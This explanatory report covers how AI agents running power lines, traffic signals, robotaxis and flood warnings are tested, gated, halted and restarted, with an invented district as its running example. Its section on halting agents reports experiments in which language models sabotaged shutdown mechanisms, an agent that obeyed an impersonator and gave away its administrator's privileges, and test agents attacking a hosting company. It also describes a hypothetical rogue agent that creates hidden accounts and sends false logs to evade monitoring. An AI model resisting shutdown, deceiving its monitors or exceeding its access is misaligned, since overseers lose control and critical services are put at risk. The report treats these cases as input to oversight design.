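The trial conditions also have to resemble those the agent will face. If severe storms affect one day in a hundred, a 104-day trial has a 35% chance of including none. Showing that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of storm days would take 300 such days, or about 82 years. The utility therefore has to rely on simulated storms, and it could return to the priority list whenever a severe storm warning is in force.

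Running many copies of an agent at once does not ensure that it is tested in varied conditions. A vendor could collect 30,000 decisions from 400 home batteries in a little over six hours, but they would all come from the same program on the same afternoon. If the weather was mild, the test would miss any fault that appears only in freezing weather, even if all 400 batteries shared it.

Updates weaken the evidence further, because a clean record is evidence only about the version that produced it. If the vendor updates the arbiter every 30 days, no version makes more than 8,640 decisions, and the upper bound never falls below about 1 in 2,900. An update to the depot's agent also makes the arbiter's record less relevant, because it changes the conditions the arbiter works in. CISA warns that even without an update, a model can become less accurate if new data differs from its training data.

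The utility can ask the vendor to keep one version of an agent unchanged while a new version runs alongside it without controlling equipment. Engineers can also test both versions on the same 30,000 past situations. If the versions differ in 600 of them, engineers can examine those decisions first. Where the versions agree, the old version's record is still useful evidence about the new one, although the two may differ in situations that have not yet happened.

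### Safety gates

No trial can rule out every failure, so an operator can also put a safety gate between the agent and the equipment, a separate check that a proposed action must pass before it takes effect.

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built a gate for agents that switch power lines, adjust generators or disconnect customers. The gate first checks that the command is in the right form. It then applies the command to a software model of the grid and calculates the resulting flows. It checks that no line is overloaded, no area is cut off, and generators and disconnections stay within their limits. If the result breaks a limit, the gate blocks the command and reports the reason to a human operator or another controller.

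Rafy tested the gate on a small standard network, using a program designed to propose unsafe actions most of the time. The program made 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials. A check of the command's form released all 421, because a dangerous command can be well formed, while the full gate released none. Rafy calculated an upper bound of 0.76% on the rate of unsafe releases, which is slightly more cautious than 3/n.

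But the gate and the scoring program used the same model of the grid, so the clean result showed only that the gate applied its own rules correctly. When Rafy then made the real capacity of every line 20% lower than the gate's records showed, the gate accepted 30% of unsafe actions. Even with a 5% error, it accepted 10%. An engineer could cause such an error in the district by replacing a damaged cable with a thinner one and forgetting to update the records. The arbiter and its gate would then both approve a load that overheats the cable.

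### Giving the gate its own evidence

A gate is more useful if it can check the agent's data as well as its arithmetic. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) compared gates on a simulated neighbourhood grid with 26 solar installations. Each request was to let some of the installations supply more power, which raises the voltage. A request was unsafe if granting it would push the voltage above the permitted limit.

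A conventional gate used the same records and grid measurements as the agent. Xia's version also read up to four customer meters near the affected installations. It then carried out a quarter or half of the action and approved the rest only if the voltage changed as predicted.

This helps, for example, when the records contain ordinary mistakes. Local power lines usually have three live wires, called phases, and small solar installations often connect to only one. If the records list an installation on the wrong phase, the agent and a conventional gate both predict a voltage rise on the wrong wire.

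| Error in the records | Unsafe requests approved by the conventional gate | Unsafe requests approved by the gate with meters and a partial trial |
|---|---|---|
| Solar installation listed on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| Line's resistance to current recorded too low | 24% | 10% |
| Automatic voltage control recorded as on when it was off | 12% | 3% |
| Voltage regulator's position recorded one step too low | 14% | 1% |

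The phase error remained the hardest to catch because the records that mislabelled the installation also listed which phase each meter was on. The meter readings were therefore not fully independent evidence, even though they came from separate devices. The utility can fix this only by checking some connections on site or working out the phases from the voltage readings.

With corrupted data, the conventional gate approved 95% of unsafe requests, compared with 3.1% for the gate using independent meters.

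The extra protection made the gate reject 22% of safe requests when the data was sound, compared with 3% for the conventional gate. All of these requests were within 1% of the voltage limit, where a small meter error can change the gate's decision, and Xia expects almost no such rejections further from it. Giving the conventional gate a wider safety margin instead, so that it stopped 0.5% below the limit, reduced its approvals under the phase error to 13% but made it reject 51% of safe requests.

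Reading customer meters on demand takes minutes, so this method suits planned changes better than emergencies. A simpler option for the district's arbiter is a current sensor on the power line, which would show the line's load directly, regardless of what the records listed. The gate could read the sensor within seconds.

Xia also offered the gate as an optional tool to two language models, which used it in at least 93% of runs. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because nearly all of them came from actions that the gate had wrongly approved. A utility should still make the gate compulsory, since a later model may skip it more often, but giving the gate better evidence would probably prevent more accidents.

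### What grid benchmarks measure

Standard tests, or benchmarks, can help an operator choose which agents to try first. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026), the broadest recent one for electricity, covers 41 kinds of engineering task, such as setting protective switches and restoring power after a fault. A program scores each answer by recalculating the physics and ignores the agent's explanation, so a persuasive explanation cannot raise the score of a bad decision.

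The two strongest agents averaged 0.97 out of 1 on the published tasks and at least 0.99 on newly generated ones, so the benchmark barely distinguishes between them. It is more useful for screening the cheaper or openly available models that a small utility might try first. Four of these, using the same surrounding software, averaged between 0.66 and 0.93. One of them fell from 0.78 to 0.44 when Trashchenkov changed that software. An operator should therefore test the whole agent it plans to install, since a score for the model alone may not apply.

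The tasks use networks with only a few connection points and do not require the agent to operate professional simulators. The results also come from particular versions in June 2026, with one run for each combination of model and software.

Trashchenkov's benchmark also had a fault much like that of a gate that uses the same data as its agent. In one task, three agents correctly identified the damaged section of line, but the scoring program marked them wrong. The benchmark's reference answers came from the same faulty code as the scoring program, so its internal checks had missed the error. Trashchenkov recommends that when every agent fails a task in the same way, the test be inspected before the agents are blamed.

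Handling large amounts of data is harder for current agents. For *PowerBench*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) created artificial records for 761 devices, with over 13 million hourly readings and almost 25,000 documents. Agents had five minutes to answer each of 300 questions, such as which of several devices had moved furthest from normal operation. The best agent answered 74.2% correctly. The benchmark tests analysis, so it gives no evidence about how safely an agent would control the devices.

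The benchmark by Mylonas and colleagues leaves out voltage limits and simplifies the calculation of power flows, but it does show whether an agent finishes its work. One model, Command-R, found 13% of the worst pairs of line failures but usually did not submit its report, so an engineer would have received only 2% of them.

Rojas and colleagues propose that evaluations also measure cost, speed and safe failure. Safe failure means reporting that a calculation did not work instead of inventing a result. This is very important for the arbiter, because the priority list can take over only if something signals that the arbiter has no valid answer.

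All three benchmarks evaluate one agent at a time. A good score is a reason to test an agent in the district's simulation, but it does not show how that agent will behave alongside the bus company's agent.

### Official test facilities

The United States opened two government test facilities for energy AI in 2026, both developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes Mjölnir, where utilities and vendors can upload AI models. The tests estimate how likely a model is to behave unsafely or reveal private data, and how well it performs when something else fails. Users can compare models on the same tests.

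Stormbreaker, which followed in July, extends this to language models and agents. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), ordinary benchmarks change only the model, so they can miss how a system will perform in a changing workplace. Stormbreaker's users can also vary the instructions, tools or surroundings, and make a scenario steadily harder until the agent fails. To test the arbiter, they could raise demand by 0.1 MW at a time until its plans stop working.

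The department invites utilities, vendors and researchers to use both facilities. Its announcements include no test results and describe no trials in which several companies' agents act on the same network. The district's utility would probably have to organise such a trial itself, and could use its connection agreements to require the bus and charging companies to supply test copies of their agents.

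## Deciding who may halt the agents

Suppose the utility's arbiter has passed its tests and now runs the district's power line. One cold evening it grants the bus depot 1 MW more than the line can carry. An engineer in the control room sees the load climbing. The arbiter's vendor could log in and shut the program down, and the bus company could unplug some buses. If the three have not agreed who should act, each may wait for the others.

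Halting authority is the recognised right to order that an agent or a group of agents stop. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that lawmakers have concentrated on the stop button and neglected the decisions around it. The article asks four questions about any system that people may need to stop:

1. What can they technically stop, how quickly, and with what side effects?
2. Who may order the stop, and who may object?
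3. What evidence is enough to justify it?
4. Whose knowledge counts in making or challenging the decision?

An escalator is the easiest case. Anyone may press its red button, which stops it at once, and anyone can see that a person is caught. Yet in February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then began reminding riders about the buttons. In July the same escalator trapped a woman, and somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

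The district's cold-store agent is much harder to stop. Perez lists six places to interrupt an agent built on a language model: the model, the connections to its tools, the server its program runs on, the servers the model runs on, the processors inside them, and the power supply. Different companies usually control them, and stopping one may leave the others running. If the model's maker closes the distributor's account, the agent can't plan anything new, but suppliers will still deliver the ten tonnes of fish it ordered at midnight. If the warehouse manager changes the buyer's email password, the orders stop but the agent still controls the refrigeration. The utility could cut the power, but the food would thaw.

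The method for halting an agent also has to work without the agent's cooperation. Perez cites experiments in which some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. Those tests were contrived, and the rate was about 16% in a benchmark of ordinary, harmless scenarios. Agents can also obey too readily. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator's privileges to a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. Someone or something other than the agent should therefore verify who sent a halt order.

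### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied how often people stop AI systems that cause harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents by what had stopped each system or, if nothing had, what could have. Perez settled their disagreements by applying fixed rules or reviewing the incidents personally, then left out 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

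In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, the system was most often stopped by a private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product (76 cases). Government agencies ordered 58 of the stops and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems, and automatic technical stops accounted for only 32 cases.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used an available one. In the other 632, a stop was possible but there was a legal or technical gap. The study calls the gap legal if the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or require their use, and technical if somebody would first have had to build the means.

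| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

In a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry trailer that its cameras did not distinguish from the bright sky. This was a technical gap. Nobody had built a system that would detect the danger, so even a regulator with unlimited powers could not have stopped the car in time.

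These figures have several weaknesses. The database collects incidents in which something went wrong, so it is less likely to include halts that prevented any harm, and the 80% figure is weak evidence about AI systems in general. The two models gave the same answer about what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but about whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez re-examined 24 difficult cases in which the models' answers had matched and found that five needed correcting.

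The large number of legal gaps depends heavily on one coding rule that classified harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by definition. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. It is also hard to tell a stop from a late reaction. Uber suspended its test programme after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and the study counts this as a stop. It does not count a shopping mall's decision to withdraw its security robots within days of one running into a child.

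The row for physical harms matters most to an infrastructure operator, and it is less affected by the deepfake rule. But of its 51 technical gaps, 18 involved chatbots, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice, while only 15 involved vehicles and 9 involved robots. This is weak evidence about power lines and traffic signals, but it still gives an operator a reason to check that a working switch exists before spending months deciding who may use it.

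### What AI laws require

The same article surveys 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Most of these call for suspending a service or revoking a licence. Only the EU act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping an AI system while it is running.

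The EU act has the most detailed provisions. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is meant as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. If the district were in the EU, its signal agent would probably qualify, but the cold store's agent would not. The feeder agent might not qualify either, because the act does not count software as AI if it only follows rules written by people.

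Article 14(4)(e) requires the signal agent's vendor, as provider, to design the agent so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. If the city, as deployer, has reason to think the agent may present a risk even when used as instructed, Article 26(5) requires the city to suspend its use and inform the vendor and the public authority that supervises such products.

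The city therefore decides whether it has reason to suspend, relying largely on instructions that the vendor wrote. Perez points out that no public authority may press the stop button. An authority that finds a risk can require the operator to correct or recall the system, but may allow up to 15 working days. The deadline for reporting a serious incident is also measured in days, so neither measure would help with an overload that develops in a minute.

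The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months for systems in this category. An operator should check the date in the current text before relying on either article.

In South Korea, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. No one has to wait for one particular official, but each agency could assume that another will make the request. In Vietnam, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident with technical measures to fix, suspend or recall the system, and the responsible agencies may also require a suspension.

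American AI laws offer much less. As introduced, Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 required operators to be able to disable an AI system's control of critical infrastructure and return control to people within a reasonable time. The enacted version requires a risk management policy instead. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in Congress but not enacted, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut a system down after a defined incident.

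### Older powers over roads and grids

The survey leaves out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as driving. An infrastructure operator should still consider these laws, because they contain some of the strongest halting powers now in use.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's cars from freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesperson, who said the agency acted because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones where people were working. Three cars had recently driven into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

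The DMV had already imposed narrower restrictions on 18 May after similar incidents, and took almost six months to move from those to a ban. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban covers Waymo's commercial and driverless-testing permits, but only on freeways, so the cars can keep operating on city streets. The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates to the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action.

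Waymo replied that the incidents near the Route 101 site had caused no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. That is a fair point, but a regulator should act before a car hits a construction worker. The DMV's delay in telling the public is harder to defend, since it announced the restriction on 17 November, six days after it took effect.

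Waymo then went further than the order required and also paused freeway driving outside California, where its cars had been using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second time in 2026 that it had halted freeway rides in California over safety (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

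California lets local emergency officials send driverless-car companies an electronic order to keep out of an area, because the state licensing department cannot clear a street for a fire engine. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that cars already inside must leave and no more may enter until the incident is over. Companies have two minutes to comply, according to Zhou's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (2026). A company that disobeys risks having its permit restricted or suspended.

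Texas introduced new robotaxi regulations after the vehicles had blocked emergency crews. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the regulations require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. Perez notes that the state's transport code also obliges the responsible department to suspend, cancel or restrict a driverless vehicle's authorisation if the vehicle is not in safe operating condition. The department judges whether a vehicle is safe, but it must act if it finds the vehicle unsafe.

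North America's high-voltage grid has a faster arrangement. Control centres called reliability coordinators, each overseeing a large region, can order grid companies and power stations to switch lines, change output or disconnect customers. The recipient must obey unless the order is physically impossible or would break safety, equipment or legal requirements, and must tell the coordinator if it can't comply. Any dispute about whether the order was right comes later. The district's utility could put the same rule in its connection agreements, so that the bus company cuts its charging when ordered and claims compensation afterwards if the order was a mistake.

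### Cutting off the electricity

Reliability coordinators disconnect customers to protect the grid. But *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully disconnect a data centre to stop the software inside it.

In one example, a mid-sized firm builds an agent from a licensed model and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and creates new accounts for itself. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original model's developer controls neither the modified agent nor the machines. Cutting the power is the last of six possible responses.

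| Response | Who would carry it out | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
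| Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it, and a court order takes time |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet and data centre companies | One missed connection is enough to keep it online |
| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses machines abroad |

The last row describes a practical problem as well as a legal one. Data centres have their own backup power, which kept them running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. A reliability coordinator's authority would not obviously help either, since a data centre drawing its normal load poses no threat to the grid. If private firms would not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route would be through the courts, with cutting the power as a weak fallback.

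Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency, which is why they chose a moderately dangerous agent on identifiable machines. They also assume that the agent cannot quickly move elsewhere. If it can, shutting down those machines is unlikely to stop it, however clear the law is.

Most of the district's agents are easier to stop, because the city or the utility knows who owns them and what they control. Cutting the electricity would usually be a poor way to do it. For example, it would leave 30 junctions without working signals, when the city only needs to disconnect the signal agent and let a timetable run the lights.

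### Stopping too late and stopping wrongly

Anyone with halting authority can make two mistakes: leaving a faulty agent running or halting a sound one. Let H be the extra harm from leaving a faulty agent running, W the cost of wrongly halting a sound one, and p the probability that the agent is faulty. Leaving it running costs p × H on average, and halting it costs (1 − p) × W. Halting is therefore the better choice when

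p > W / (W + H).

Suppose that wrongly halting the signal agent for an hour would cost drivers and pedestrians €2,000 in delays, while leaving a faulty one running would cost €48,000. The engineer should halt it if the chance of a fault is above 4%. On a stormy night, wrongly halting the flood-warning agent might cost €300,000, because the duty officer would lose the best available forecast, and leaving it running with a fault might cost €200,000. The threshold is then 60%. On a dry day, wrongly halting it would cost almost nothing, so the officer can halt it on a slight suspicion.

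People who bear different costs will use different thresholds for halting an agent. If the signal agent's vendor would also lose €30,000 in fees and reputation by halting a sound agent, its threshold rises from 4% to 40%. Incentives are therefore a reason for care in deciding who holds the power to halt agents, but they do not rule anyone out, because the people with the right incentives may not know enough to act.

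*The operator* is usually the best choice for everyday halts. Its staff watch the equipment, know the local conditions and run the fallback. But they are under pressure to keep the service going, and people sometimes fail to use a stop even when it is their duty. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach becomes unstable, yet Perez cites a study that found they do so only about 3% of the time. An operator can reduce this risk by making some halts automatic. For example, the system could switch to the priority list when the power line is nearly full, so that staff don't have to interrupt the arbiter under pressure.

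*The vendor* can halt every copy of an agent at once and may learn of a fault in another city before the local operator does. Waymo's wider pause shows that a company will sometimes stop more than the law requires. But a vendor in another country may not know that the district is in the middle of an evacuation. The vendor should have to call the control room before halting anything that moves equipment, unless the agent is already causing harm.

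A regulator can overrule both of them, and it can act before anyone has proved the cause. The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash in March 2019, long before investigators had finished, but two days after China and one day after Europe's regulator. A process that takes days can work for a recurring fault in a fleet, but it is too slow for an overloaded line.

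Regulators can also halt more than they need to. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore full access until 1 July. If the cold store's agent had relied on one of them, the warehouse would have lost its software because of a dispute unrelated to food. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a judge blocked a six-month halt to deepwater drilling because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded.

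Perez proposes that emergency orders state their reasons, expire unless renewed, set conditions for restarting and allow a prompt review. These requirements would limit the damage from a mistaken order without making the regulator wait for certainty. Perez proposes them for orders to companies that host or connect AI systems, but they would also suit a taxi regulator's orders.

Bystanders often see the danger first, and railways have a useful compromise on how much power to give them. If a passenger on a modern train pulls the alarm at a platform, the brakes apply. Between stations, the alarm alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform instead of stranding people in a smoky tunnel. Similarly, any employee at a California oil refinery may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge may order it.

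The usefulness of an alarm like this depends on the response. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw no response. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. False alarms also cause delays. One British train company recorded 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

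In the district, anyone should be able to press a red button to stop a public charger, because a prank would at worst leave one car not fully charged. A pedestrian should not be able to switch off 30 sets of traffic lights, but should be able to report a fault from any junction and get an answer within a minute or two.

The target of an agent's actions can also stop the agent. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team and its agents blocked the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own test agents four days later. An operator should have the right to block any agent from its equipment immediately and find the owner afterwards.

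### Taking back a warning

Halting an agent does not recall the messages it has sent. On 13 January 2018, during an exercise, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false alert to phones across the state, saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. Staff cancelled the alert within several minutes, but this only stopped it from reaching more phones. People who had already received it got no correction on their phones until 38 minutes after the alert.

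The agency that issued the warning had planned who could start an alert much more carefully than who could end one. One person could send the warning, but nobody had prepared a message to retract it, and officials consulted the federal emergency agency before sending one.

The district's flood-warning agent has the same problem. The city should write the retraction in advance and give the duty officer the power to send it without asking another level of government. The retraction should go out through every channel that carried the warning.

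But a wrong retraction could be deadlier than a false alarm, because people might return to homes that are about to flood. As soon as the officer seriously doubts the warning, they could send an interim message telling people that the city is checking it and that they should stay somewhere safe. The full retraction would wait for a second official's agreement and for evidence independent of the agent, such as a river gauge reading and a report from someone at the riverbank.

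### Overseers who take the blame

Naming a person to watch an agent may do little to make it safer. People who monitor a machine that rarely needs them become less alert, and they tend to defer to it even when it is wrong. Perez cites a review of 41 policies on human oversight, which concluded that the policies rely on checks people cannot perform. The named person can become what the researchers Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a system they do not control.

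In the troubling case of the 2018 Uber crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company. The driver had been looking at a phone and bore some of the blame. But Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and that software was not designed to alert the driver to brake.

An operator can test whether an overseer has real control. For the engineer who watches the arbiter, the test could be a surprise drill in which the line's sensor shows an overload but the arbiter's screen shows nothing wrong. The engineer should notice the difference, have time to act, and be able to disconnect the arbiter without calling the vendor. If several engineers fail, the problem is most likely the screen, the workload or the switch, and the utility's managers should be accountable for it.

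The operator should also promise in writing not to punish an honest halt that turns out to be unnecessary. An engineer who correctly halts agents right at the 4% threshold will stop a sound one 24 times out of 25. An engineer who expects a reprimand for each of those halts will wait for more evidence than the public would want.

### Halting authority in the invented district

The city, the utility and the other owners could agree on the following arrangement. Each time limit starts when the evidence appears or, if one person instructs another, when the order is given. The reviewer is never the person who ordered the halt.

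| What stops | Who may stop it | On what evidence | How fast | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One public charger | Anyone present | Visible danger | At once, by red button | Charging company, the next day |
| Signal agent at one junction | Police officer or duty traffic engineer | Danger at the junction, or lights that do not match the traffic | 1 minute | City traffic manager, the next day |
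| Signal agent at all 30 junctions | Duty traffic engineer; the vendor after calling the engineer | The same fault at several junctions, or a fault found in another city | 5 minutes | Reviewer outside the traffic department, within a week |
| Arbiter | Independent sensor or control-room engineer | More than 7.6 MW for a minute, or an allocation the engineer considers unsafe | Seconds for the sensor, 1 minute for the engineer | Utility's safety manager; the electricity regulator if customers lose power |
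| Feeder agent | Control-room engineer | A switch position that contradicts the voltage readings | 1 minute | Utility's safety manager, the next day |
| Charging by the depot, public chargers and home batteries, and the cold store's extra cooling | Control-room engineer, under the connection agreements; the battery manufacturer has to agree separately | A line close to its limit | 2 minutes, then the utility disconnects the load | Independent arbitrator, who can award compensation |
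| Cold-store agent's orders and emails | Warehouse manager | An order or message that nobody can explain | 5 minutes | Distributor's technical owner, the next day |
| Taxis in one area | Police or fire officer in charge | An emergency at the scene | 2 minutes; expires after 4 hours unless renewed | City, within a week |
| Taxi fleet on one type of road, or everywhere | Licensing regulator | One serious incident, or repeated ones after a warning | 24 hours, with reasons published the same day | Court or tribunal |
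| Flood-warning agent | Duty officer | Forecasts that contradict the river gauges | 5 minutes | Head of the flood office, the next day |
| A flood warning already sent | Duty officer for the interim message; duty officer and a senior official for the retraction | Serious doubt for the interim message; a gauge and a person at the river for the retraction | 5 minutes for the interim message; 10 minutes after confirmation for the retraction | Independent emergency-planning reviewer, within a week |

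## Halting agents safely and restarting them

An engineer with the authority to halt an agent can still cause an accident by doing so, because stopping the software doesn't determine what the equipment does next. Shutting down a machine that has no software can carry the same risk. On the evening of 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Its driver had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. The air leaked away, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the town centre, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

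Perez points out that regulators responded with rules on how crews must secure a parked train, not on when to stop one. An operator of AI agents needs similar rules that treat a halt as a procedure with several steps.

### At once, in sequence or in coordination

Perez compares three older machines that people stop in different ways. An escalator can stop at once because it is normally safe when it isn't moving. A sudden stop can still throw riders off balance, so some escalators slow down over about 1.5 metres in an ordinary halt, but not when someone presses the emergency button.

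Operators have to shut down a refinery in sequence because it holds hot, pressurised or reacting material, and cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause an explosion or leak. Trained staff follow a written procedure, and automatic systems take over if a reading crosses a set threshold.

On a railway, stopping one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do, so the crew and signallers have to coordinate.

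| Method | What goes wrong if people ignore it | Example in the invented district |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Harm continues while staff work through a checklist | A public charger that is giving off smoke |
| In sequence | The halt itself causes damage | The cold store's agent, which has orders on the way and food to keep frozen |
| In coordination | Other agents carry on as if nothing had changed | The signal agent, whose lights affect the taxis and buses |

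Many agents need a mixture of these methods. As Perez notes, a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent. The warehouse manager should first block the cold-store agent from sending new orders, then list the orders it has already placed before cancelling any. If the manager began by closing the email account, suppliers' replies would bounce and nobody would know which lorries were coming.

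### Safe states and fallbacks

A safe state is a condition in which equipment can be left without its agent and cause no harm. Before each agent starts work, an operator should write down its safe state and the fallback that will take over.

| Agent | Safe state | Fallback | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signal agent | Lights keep changing in the usual order, with enough time to cross | The timetable stored in each controller, or police officers if the power fails | The timetable is years out of date |
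| Robotaxi | The car stands clear of traffic and passengers can get out | Remote staff, or a driver who comes to fetch it | The battery runs flat, or too many cars need help |
| Home-battery agent | Output falls gradually to zero, unless the home has lost mains power | A fixed charging timetable in each battery | Thousands of batteries stop together |
| Cold-store agent | No new orders go out, and the food stays below −18 °C | The manager orders from a standard list, and a thermostat runs the refrigeration | Nobody knows what the agent has promised suppliers |
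| Flood-warning agent | Existing warnings stay in force, and the public knows that automatic forecasts are off | The duty officer reads the river gauges | Warnings expire unnoticed |

Switching equipment off is often unsafe. If traffic signals go dark, drivers have to work out who goes first at every junction. Showing red in every direction is safe for a few seconds, but after several minutes some drivers will go through anyway. Even switching the signals to a timetable needs care. Each controller should finish its current green and let the junction clear before starting the new sequence, or it could release cars towards a pedestrian who is halfway across.

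The operator should also ask how long a safe state will last. The train at Lac-Mégantic was secure only while its locomotive ran.

### The danger of stopping a warning agent

Halting the flood-warning agent creates a danger because residents who receive no warning will assume there is no flood. Software can also treat a missing warning as a sign of safety. The district's taxis, for example, avoid River Road while a signed flood warning is valid. If the city halts the agent at 7 p.m. and the warning expires at 8, the taxis will start using River Road again even if it is flooded.

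Nineteenth-century railways had a good answer to this problem. Crews warned approaching trains with detonators, small explosive charges that went off under the wheels. According to an 1898 rule book that Perez quotes, a driver who heard one and then saw no further signal had to treat the missing signal as a danger signal. The city could apply the same principle by extending every active warning for three hours when it halts the agent. It should also post a notice on its website that automatic forecasts are off, instead of showing an empty list of warnings.

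The fallback may also give people less warning. Suppose the agent normally forecasts a flood six hours ahead, the upstream gauges give two hours' notice, and evacuating River Road takes three hours. An officer who waits for the gauges to rise will start the evacuation too late. While the agent is off, the officer therefore has to act on weaker evidence, such as heavy rain in the hills, and accept more false alarms.

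### Robotaxis in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote employee and waits for the reply before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and added to the congestion.

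Waymo (2026) later gave a more detailed account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops in which a car stood for at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, so somebody had to fetch the car in at most 63. That matches the city's count of more than 60, reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The 1,593 stops include some caused by ordinary congestion rather than dark signals.

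The effect on emergency services is harder to measure. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand. In a filing, the city's transport agency, SFMTA, cites reports of three events in which robotaxis directly affected the fire department's response. Both figures could be right because they count different things.

Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable precaution for one car but a hazard when many cars do it at once. In an invented example, 40 remote assistants each take a minute to answer a request. If the cars send 50 requests a minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. If requests then fall to 30 a minute, the queue takes another half hour to clear, so an operator has to notice the surge early.

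Waymo's requests surged at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55. It told cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Some cars were already on their way back because Waymo's facilities had begun losing power at about 3 p.m. A fallback such as returning to a depot is much less useful if the power outage that makes it necessary can also disable it.

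The company has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send requests less often. Both changes address the cause of the December backlog, but the next mass stoppage had a different cause.

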